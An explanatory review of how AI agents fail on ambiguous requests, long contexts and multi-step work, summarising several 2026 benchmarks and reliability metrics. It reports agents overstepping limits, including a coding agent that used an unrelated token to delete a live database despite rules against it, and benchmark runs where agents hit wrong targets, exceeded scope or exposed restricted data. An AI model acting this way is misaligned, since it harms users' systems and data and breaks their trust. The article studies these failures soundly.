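# How AI agents fail on ambiguous requests, long contexts and multi-step workflows

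## How an agent works and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. A coding assistant that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again is an agent. So is a customer-service system that looks up an order and refunds it. The tools are ordinary software, such as a file reader, a web search or a command line.

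Agents have become good at long jobs, at least in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly improving at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's systems can carry out research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, provided the tasks are well defined and a human directs the work. METR, the evaluation organisation where Kinniment and colleagues work, also designs its test tasks to be self-contained and well specified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project.

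Agents can do long work, but it is an open question where they still fail and how often. They have trouble when the request leaves something open, when the text they must keep track of grows long, and when the work consists of many steps that depend on one another. To see why, it helps to know what happens during a run, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request until the agent stops.

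### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text. The model receives this text as tokens (word pieces, each with a number in the model's vocabulary) and produces more tokens, which form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the text and sends the extended text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. That message usually reports that the work is done, but it can also be a question to the user.

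The pattern goes back to a 2023 method called ReAct, which interleaved written reasoning, actions and observations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes it as still the dominant design.

The context is all the text that the model receives at a step. Codex sends the full history each time, so the context at step 60 contains the results of the previous 59 steps. Every model has a context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and Bolin notes that this can exhaust the window. Codex therefore uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. If a detail is lost, the model has to do without it or fetch it again with a tool.

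### Model and harness

The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input and runs its tool calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the model as a function that turns a context into an output, and the harness as the external system that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its notes and when it may stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026 with popularizing the slogan "Agent = Model + Harness".

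Harnesses differ in ways that directly affect how agents fail. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent benchmark, checks the length of the context after every tool result and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold. Another harness may use a different threshold, offer different tools or make it easier for the agent to ask the user a question. Developers also change harnesses much more often than they retrain models, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) warns that a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

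A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. The same change of harness can help one model and hurt another. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on the same computer tasks, with parts of the instructions blurred or removed. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of one DeepSeek model by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of an OpenAI model by 8.1.

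### One task, followed through

A user might give an agent an everyday job such as "Put together my expense report from my emails and the receipts in them, but don't send it until I've looked at it."

The agent starts by searching the mailbox, but the request does not say which period to cover. It could mean last month, the last quarter or everything since the previous report. The agent may be able to infer the period from the sent mail. If that contains a report ending on 31 August, the next one presumably starts on 1 September. Without such a clue, only the user knows the period. A gap that the agent cannot fill by exploring or inferring is called a blocker, and the agent must ask the user about it.

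Suppose the agent settles on a period and starts opening messages. The full text of each message goes into the context, including quoted replies, legal footers and hotel advertising. One early message contains the company's expense policy. By the fortieth receipt, a large amount of mostly useless text follows that policy and the user's instruction not to send anything, and the harness may already have compacted both.

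Then the agent misreads a receipt and enters an 18.40 taxi ride in the spreadsheet as 184.00. The travel subtotal and the grand total are now both 165.60 too high. If the wrong total exceeds the limit above which the company wants a manager's signature, the agent will add a request for one. The mistake is hard to notice because every later step is correct given its input, and the sums in the spreadsheet add up.

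### Three situations, and where they run together

An underspecified request does not settle what the user wants, either because it is ambiguous, meaning that it has several reasonable readings, or because information is missing. Huang and colleagues classify each gap by which of these two kinds it is and by what it is about. They call the middle category of the second classification "context", by which they mean the sources, tools and scope of the job. "Inputs" is a safer word, because "context" can also mean the text in the model's window. The examples below apply their scheme to the expense report.

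| The gap concerns | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Sort out my expenses" (a draft, or a filed claim?) | Receipts arrive with no task stated |
| The inputs | "The trip to Berlin", when there were two | No period given |
| The constraints | "Be careful with private mail" | No mention that the user wants to check the report first |

A clarification is a question the agent asks the user to get information or permission that the task needs. Rereading a file or checking a tool's result does not count.

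The long-context situation arises when the agent must find and use material scattered through a text that has grown long, even if all of it still fits in the context window. It has no fixed threshold in tokens. Overflow creates a further problem because the harness must then discard or condense some of the text.

In multi-step work, the number of steps matters less than how they depend on each other. A dependent step is one that needs the correct result of an earlier step. METR contrasts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times, with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The expense report has both independent and dependent steps. Misreading one receipt doesn't affect the reading of the next, but the total depends on all of them.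 Per-step reliability, the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly, therefore matters most for steps that later work depends on.

In practice the three situations overlap. A long workflow usually produces a long context, because every tool result stays in the text. Gaps in a request often appear only midway through the work. For example, nobody may think about how to treat a hotel bill that covers two working nights and a private weekend until the agent opens it. If the agent guesses at the outset which period the user meant, every later step depends on that guess. Compaction can also drop a restriction the user stated, which leaves the model with an incomplete request.

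This makes it hard to tell from a single failed run what went wrong. If the agent sends the report without permission, it may have lost track of the instruction in a long text, or it may have thought "looked at it" included looking at a summary it had already shown the user. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by holding the task fixed and varying one thing. For example, Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of their 48 tasks, one complete and six that each had a particular kind of gap.

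### Finished, permitted, or both

An agent's final report is poor evidence of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Testers therefore inspect the final state of the files or records, and often the log of actions.

An agent succeeds only if it finishes the requested work (completion) and respects the user's restrictions (compliance). These can be checked separately. Suppose a user asks for an expense report and wants to review it before it is sent. If the agent gets the totals right but sends the report without that review, it has finished the work but broken a restriction. If it stops halfway without touching anything it shouldn't, it has complied but left the work unfinished.

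Huang and colleagues score each run in this way, and two of their recorded runs show that an agent can pass one check and fail another. In both, the agent had to set access permissions on a directory. In the first, it used four of the five required tools but never ran the validation step, so the run was compliant but incomplete. In the second, it did all the work correctly but also opened a private access profile and an audit file that were off limits, so the run counted as a failure even though it was complete.

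Averages can completely hide the difference between finishing a run and succeeding at it. In the same experiment, agents given complete instructions finished 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the request, agents finished 77.5% of runs and succeeded in none. However, the scoring still enforced the missing restrictions, and in one example the altered request even encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. The result shows how leaving a rule unstated can harm the user, but it is weak evidence about whether agents would break a stated rule.

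Completion is also an imperfect measure. Nobody answered questions in this experiment, so a run usually counted as incomplete if the agent stopped to ask a necessary question, even though asking may have been the right thing to do.

### Once, or every time

An agent may get different results on the same task from one run to the next, because the model samples its output with some randomness. A single success rate does not capture this variation, so researchers use two further measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second, pass^k, for customer-service agents. It is the probability that all k runs succeed.

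Suppose a tester runs an agent n times on a task and counts c successes. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator counts the possible sets of k runs out of n. C(c, k) counts the sets that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only failures. The tester calculates this for each task and averages the results.

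With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, this counting formula gives the correct value on average, whereas cubing the observed success rate, which here gives 51%, overestimates it.

If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80% and its runs are independent, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. For eight runs it is 17%. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is above 99%. Which number matters depends on the use. A programmer with good automatic tests can let the agent try three times and keep a version that passes. Someone who hands over a similar expense report every month can't check the result without redoing the work, and has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight good reports in a row.

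This arithmetic holds for one task with one success rate, but not for the average of a test suite, because success rates differ between tasks. METR found that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its limit, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. If it solved each task in that last third in half of its runs, the average would be 50%. Cubing that average would give a pass^3 of 12.5%, but the true figure would be 37.5%.

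More recent agents show the same unevenness. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in realistic product settings. The best of its eleven models, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 74% of runs. It solved 59% of tasks in all three runs and 88% at least once. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been about 40% and 98%. It failed 12% of tasks in all three runs, and solved another 29% in some runs but not others.

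## What agents do when a request leaves something open

An agent that lacks information can look for it, ask the user, or assume something and carry on. Assuming is the easiest, because tools need exact inputs. A mailbox search needs a start date and a delete command needs a name, whether or not the user gave one. The model therefore fills in a date or name, usually a plausible one, and the tool runs.

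Suppose the agent preparing the expense report searches from 1 September, but the user wanted everything since July. The mailbox returns a list of messages, with no error or other sign that the July and August receipts are missing. The agent may then read the messages, fill in the spreadsheet and add up the total without a mistake. The assumed start date appears only in one argument of one early tool call, so neither the user nor the model at a later step has much reason to question it.

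Agents that query databases have the same problem, which *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) calls the intent gap. The paper's example is a question about how many accounts were reachable from a given account "during March", which could refer to when the contacts took place or when someone recorded them. The agent must choose one meaning to write a query, and the database will execute either query correctly. Checking the execution therefore shows that the number follows from the query, but not that the query matches what the user meant.

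Agents sometimes guess even after noticing that a request leaves something open. Zhang cites research showing that agents that translate questions into database queries often abandoned clarification questions they had already identified. They could then return results that looked correct but rested on unchecked assumptions.

### A deleted production database

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

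SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when it found that a credential did not match. It looked for a way to fix this by itself and found, in an unrelated file, an access token, which works like a password for programs. It then used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

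According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Railway's API treated the agent's command like one from any other program with a valid token and carried it out immediately. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion.

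*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Abdelwahab explains that Railway recovered all the data, including the backups that early reports said were gone, which the deletion had made look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

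When the agent acted, it was still unclear why the credential had failed and whether the volume belonged to staging or to the live system. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent for an explanation. *AI agent goes rogue*, by robotcentral, reproduces part of the reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence about what caused its action, since it may be just a plausible account of the log, but this one fits the commands the agent ran.

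*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a case of underspecification, because the user meant the work to stay in staging and the instruction did not enforce that. Underspecification is only part of the explanation. Farrant reports that the agent's reply listed safety rules it had violated, including one against running destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. If that is accurate, at least one relevant restriction was in place and the agent broke it. No one had asked it to delete anything, either. The gap in the instruction left the agent something to guess about, but a token with narrower permissions or a delay before the deletion took effect would have greatly reduced the damage from a wrong guess.

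### Six kinds of gap on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues built AM-BENCH, their October 2026 experiment, to measure how often agents guess wrongly and which gaps do the most damage, since one incident can't show either. Its 48 tasks cover ordinary computer work such as sales reports, scheduling, file handling and software repair. An OpenAI model helped draft the six incomplete versions of each task, and the researchers reviewed them. Three of the tasks show how the wording changes. "Inputs" again means what Huang and colleagues call "context".

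| What is open | Complete request | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (summarizing a file) | Count the lines in the file and submit the number | "Pick a suitable summary" of the file | Names the file but asks for nothing |
| Inputs (sales report) | Use only the authoritative source; an example shows the format to submit | Work out the right source from those available | No guidance on choosing the source or submitting the result |
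| Constraints (scheduling a meeting) | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Do not retrieve "clearly" secret material; decide whether a profile is needed | No ban on protected material |

Huang and colleagues ran two DeepSeek models, two OpenAI models and GLM-5.3 in each of four harnesses. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each kind of request.

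| Version of the request | Finished the work | Respected the restrictions | Did both (success) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

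Each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few odd tasks don't explain the decline. But the rows measure different failures, and some of the low scores would be hard for any agent to avoid.

**Goals.** If a request only names a file, an agent can't tell that the user wants its lines counted. Nobody was available to answer questions, so an agent could do little better than stop, and 80.0% of the runs with a missing goal ended with the work unfinished and no restriction broken. But only 31.8% of all runs with a missing goal contained a question to the user.

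Ambiguous goals are more revealing because the agent has several possible goals to choose from. The researchers closely examined the tool calls of one combination, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the goal was ambiguous, 72.8% of its runs used a tool that served a goal other than the intended one, compared with 4.9% when the request was complete. Some of those choices may have been sensible. For example, most people would accept a short description of a file's content as a summary, but only the line count is scored as correct. The 25.0% success rate therefore measures how often the agents achieved the goal the researchers had in mind, and the other 75% of runs were not necessarily unreasonable.

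**Inputs.** Agents spent the most effort when they had to work out which source to use. They used 69% more tokens with ambiguous inputs than with complete requests, and succeeded about a third as often. In the combination examined closely, 75.3% of runs with ambiguous inputs consulted a distractor, such as a similar but non-authoritative source, compared with 1.2% of runs with complete requests. About half of the ambiguous-input runs that consulted a distractor still finished the task.

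Zhang cites a test in which a short document defining a business's measures raised the accuracy of generated database queries by 17 to 23 percentage points. The document supplied background knowledge that a company's staff share but its database does not record. The test used a single dataset, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

Gaps in the constraints barely affected whether agents finished the task. With ambiguous constraints, 38.6% of all runs finished the task but violated a constraint. A user who looked only at the finished report or calendar invitation would not have noticed the violation.

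The researchers scored agents against restrictions they had never been given, but an agent that happened to leave the protected material alone could still have passed. The zero for missing constraints also reflects a change in what the agents could learn from the tools. In the complete scheduling task, the description of the validation packet says that the packet exposes protected credentials and is not needed. When the constraints are missing, the description says only that the complete validation packet is available for the task. An agent that takes the packet, as the request encourages it to, fails.

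In a narrower comparison of 33 tasks, GLM-5.3 in Codex had access to the same two kinds of restricted tool in every version of each task. It exposed sensitive data in none of its 99 runs with complete requests, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing constraints. Even the 56 exposures under ambiguous constraints are hard to interpret as disobedience. For example, the ambiguous scheduling request still bans clearly secret material, but the tool description describes the packet only as something used to complete the submission and doesn't mention credentials. The agent might discover that the packet contains them only after opening it.

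Agents rarely asked about constraints, doing so in 5.8% of runs when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.9% when they were missing. To estimate how much answers might have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The difference makes sense, because a request can look complete without a constraint but not without a goal. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that the user's answer restores everything missing. LHAW, another benchmark, instead gives agents a tool for asking a user questions.

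The scoring also affects how the models rank. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete requests, but came fourth and fifth when averaged over the six kinds of gap, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash led with 24.8%. The two OpenAI models also left more work unfinished for reasons other than the time limit. Guessing sometimes earns credit and stopping at a gap never does, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model handles gaps most sensibly. All five models date from around mid-2026 and are weaker than the best available at the end of the year.

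### Acting on the wrong target

AM-BENCH counts a run as a failure if the agent stops, whereas UnderSpecBench, by Ji and colleagues, distinguishes agents that do nothing from agents that do damage. Its 69 tasks cover operations work (the upkeep of software systems), such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The tasks involving data destruction, for instance, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

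For each task, the environment and the correct action stay the same while the wording of the request varies in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one with hints of a live system.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Reach** has two levels, a contained system where a mistake does little harm and a shared or live system where it could affect others.

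This 4 × 4 × 2 grid produces 32 wordings per task and 2,208 requests in total. Vague intent is roughly a gap in the goal, and a vague target is a gap in the inputs. Reach changes how much harm a mistake would do, but it doesn't remove any information the agent needs.

The agents worked in isolated containers, with the usual prompts for user approval switched off. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and checked the agent's commands. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and excessive scope if the action went further than necessary, for example if a cleanup command reached beyond the intended folder. A run could have both faults. It counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action with neither fault.

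The most prominent result is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The introduction reports it this way, but the abstract mistakenly gives the same range as a share of all runs, including the many in which agents did nothing. In the detailed results for Codex-5.1-mini in the Codex harness, 15.5% of all runs were safe successes and 32.6% crossed a boundary, so the agent acted in 48.1%. Dividing 32.6 by 48.1 gives 67.8%, the top of the range. The same calculation for every combination of model and harness confirms that the introduction is correct.

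| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with an action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

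Between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs therefore crossed a boundary. This share is the chance of damage when someone sends an agent a request like these. If the agent is already known to have changed something, the share of actions that went wrong is more useful. The paper's figures for runs with no recorded effect are less reliable. Adding them to the safe successes and boundary crossings gives totals of 115% to 121%, when by the paper's own definitions they should come to 100%.

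Uncertainty about the target did by far the most harm. When the request named a unique object, 67.9% of actions were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, only 8.6% were, and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Vague intent had a weaker effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% of actions to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can infer from its surroundings. An agent can often work out what the user wants done with an object if only one fits the description, but if four old branches fit, nothing in the repository shows which one the user meant.

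Results at the vaguest level should be read with the same caution as those for AM-BENCH's ambiguous goals, because the checker accepts only one object and an agent that picks a reasonable candidate is usually marked wrong. Here, however, the agent could avoid the error by asking or by leaving everything alone, and it often did neither. At this level, the most cautious combination still acted in 36.4% of runs, and the least cautious acted in 81.3%.

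The stakes made little difference to what the agents did. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or live ones, and their actions were about equally safe in both. This may be partly because only the wording signalled the danger, while the environment stayed the same. PocketOS is an example of why the result matters.

Even when the request named the target uniquely, 31.4% of actions went too far. Some of those requests were vague about intent, so the figure doesn't isolate how agents act on complete instructions, but it suggests that some agents used broader commands than they needed. The rate of excessive scope also varied by type of system. It was 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks such as managing issues, code and build files, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two areas, one setting often governs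 many services, so an agent can edit the right setting and still affect services the user never mentioned.

Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in only 1.7%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. When the intent was vague, there was no such obvious question to ask, and agents asked less often at the vaguest level than at the level before it.

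These rates come from small or older models working without supervision, so they are not an estimate of how often agents damage real systems. In normal use, the user often has to approve each risky command. That protection depends on the user's attention, and Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are surely correct, but a user who approves almost everything can easily approve a mistaken deletion.

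### Requests that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, the user may fill a gap a few messages later, which should solve the problem if the model then drops whatever it had assumed. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026). They split complete instructions into small pieces of information and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. By the end, the model had received the same information as in the complete version.

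Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task. Earlier tests had mostly missed the problem because, as *SeDT* (2026) points out, they gave each turn a self-contained subtask. A model could do well on those without combining information from several turns.

Laban and colleagues separate aptitude, how well a model does when a conversation goes well, from unreliability, the spread between its good and bad runs. Aptitude fell by only 16% on average. Unreliability rose much more, and the best and worst simulated conversations for the same instruction differed by about 50 percentage points. Models that were steadier with complete instructions became about as unreliable as the rest.

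Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to models proposing full answers before they had all the information and filling the gaps with assumptions. When a later message contradicted an assumption, the models patched their earlier answer, so their answers became more bloated. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Their long replies probably made the problem worse by adding more assumptions to the conversation.

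Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customer records by date, and mentions two messages later that some records have no date. If the model has already written the function, it may add a special case to code designed for records that all have dates. The next requirement then has to fit around both the original code and the patch. A model that waited could have designed for missing dates from the start.

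*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tracked a similar problem across 542 programming tasks, each with eight turns of new requirements. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to add error handling or accept more kinds of input were the most disruptive, because the new logic had to remain compatible with everything before it. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. The cause was also somewhat different, since new requirements can break correct code even if the model never made a wrong assumption.

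Newer models still have the problem, at least on some tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 on four sets of tasks. Its simulated users revealed details gradually, but also revised them or switched to a different request. Models that did well when given the complete request usually did worse in these conversations. The losses were particularly large in web search and in SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, even though the longer conversations allowed more tool calls in total. Several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls on the software tasks. This test is harder than the original because changing a requirement makes earlier work wrong even if the agent had assumed nothing.

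*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, stays closer to the original design. It compares performance on the complete question with performance when the question is rewritten as clues, given either one at a time or all in a single message. The single message serves as a control. If a model also does badly on it, rewriting the question as clues has made it harder, and the conversation isn't the only cause. The study found a widespread gap in performance between the conversation and the complete question.

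Some models do much better on simpler material. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models had to ask for facts missing from arithmetic problems. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash did about as well over several turns as when they could request everything at once, but two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models did markedly worse over several turns on the more complex problems. Those two models could do the arithmetic, so the researchers attribute the difficulty to keeping track of which facts were still missing. The test also made it clear that facts were missing and that the models had to ask for them. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, models could answer after the first message, and many did.

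## Whether agents ask for missing information, and when asking helps

When a request leaves something out, an agent can look it up, choose for itself, or ask the user. A colleague preparing someone's expense report has the same options. They would look up the date of the last report, pick a file name without comment, and ask only whether an extra night in Berlin was private.

Asking makes sense when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. In the simplest case, the answer settles the matter, and without it the agent would act on its best guess. The agent should then ask if

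(chance that the guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of asking)

If a report for the wrong period wastes 20 minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes 2, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A badly chosen file name takes ten seconds to change, so it is never worth a 2-minute question. Recovering from the deletion of a live database may take days, so even a small doubt justifies asking. Searching the sent mail takes almost none of the user's time, so the agent should try that first.

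In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it breaks the user's concentration, it delays the work until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. The chance that the guess is wrong is harder to determine because the agent has to estimate it, so an overconfident agent can follow the rule perfectly and still guess far too often.

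Software can make asking less disruptive. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model behaves this way.

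### Why models tend to guess

Coding agents such as Claude Code already have a tool for asking the user questions, so the lack of one doesn't explain why they guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, attribute the guessing to incentives. Most benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result. If a detail is missing, an agent that silently assumes the right value gets the same score as one that asked. An agent that assumes the wrong value scores zero, but so does one that stops to ask, as in AM-BENCH, so guessing can only improve the score.

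They argue that training has a similar bias because it rewards finished tasks and answers that people like, and neither reward penalizes a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that developers mostly train models to answer questions, and that the usual training data for clarifying questions rewards fluent wording more than useful content.

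The argument about incentives is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of their effect. Its best support comes from experiments in which models began to ask better questions after researchers changed the reward. A model may also guess because it never noticed that information was missing. In that case, a reward for asking helps only if it teaches the model to notice.

### Removing pieces from tasks that work

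LHAW removes information from requests to test whether agents ask for it. Pu and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software; and MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to choose among tools from many services. They kept tasks on which the models did reasonably well with complete instructions, so that a later failure would probably come from the missing information.

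A language model first splits each request into small removable pieces and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value without being told. The pieces are then ranked by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One task asks for a payroll file with a particular name. The name has criticality 1, because the checker looks for that file, and guessability 0, so its priority is 1. The attendance data the agent needs is just as critical, but the agent might find it by listing the folder, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 0.5. A detail with an obvious default has a priority of 0. The formula is a rough version of the rule for asking, where criticality represents the harm a wrong guess would do and (1 − guessability) represents the chance of making one.

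These scores are only a model's opinion, so Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each damaged request and labelled it by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeed, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** the runs all reach the same successful result, so the agent can evidently infer what is missing.

They discarded requests that had turned into different but complete tasks. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists all users has correctly done what the request says.

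Trial runs are a better way to judge ambiguity than reading the request, but the labels they produce are not exact. An agent that would succeed 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three runs in a row, so some requests may be labelled outcome-critical when they are just hard. The label also depends on the agent. On the software tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without the missing information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

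The final benchmark has 285 requests, each with one or two pieces deleted. The clearest results come from the 100 based on MCP-Atlas, where each request has its own original task. The agents attempted these requests with and without a simulated user, which had the original request and answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The success rates are pass@3, which counts a request as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

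| Model | Complete request | Pieces missing, no user | Pieces missing, user available | Points gained per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

(Another table in the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro 77% with the user available.)

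The user's answers recovered 43–67% of what each model had lost. The size of the loss partly reflects the choice of requests, half of which were outcome-critical. On those, success rose from 8–14% without a user to 52–76% with one. On the benign requests, agents succeeded at least 90% of the time without help, so asking could improve results only slightly and would interrupt the user.

The last column divides the gain in success by the total number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked in nearly every run, often more than once, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.2's approach may still be sensible if answering a question takes the user ten seconds and a failed task wastes an hour.

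The ratio is also unreliable when the gain is small. The study's highest ratio, 0.24, is for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where it rarely asked and gained 4.8 points. On the software tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when it had the question tool. Answers can't have caused that, so differences of a few points may well be chance. GPT-5.2's gain on the same tasks is less likely to be chance, because it asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while the other three models asked in at most 12% and gained at most 4 points.

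How often a model asks depends a good deal on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas. When told that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess, the model asked 266 questions and its partial-progress score rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. The average gain was about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the next 142. The model also judged fairly well when to ask, with about one question per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and about one in five runs when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

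### Vague wording and missing wording

LHAW can also replace a detail with a vague phrase instead of deleting it. In a request to format a spreadsheet, the exact code for sky blue becomes "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues compared the two methods on TheAgentCompany, where Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the requests with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague phrases. They suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing, but that a phrase such as "the file" leads it to make a wrong assumption with confidence.

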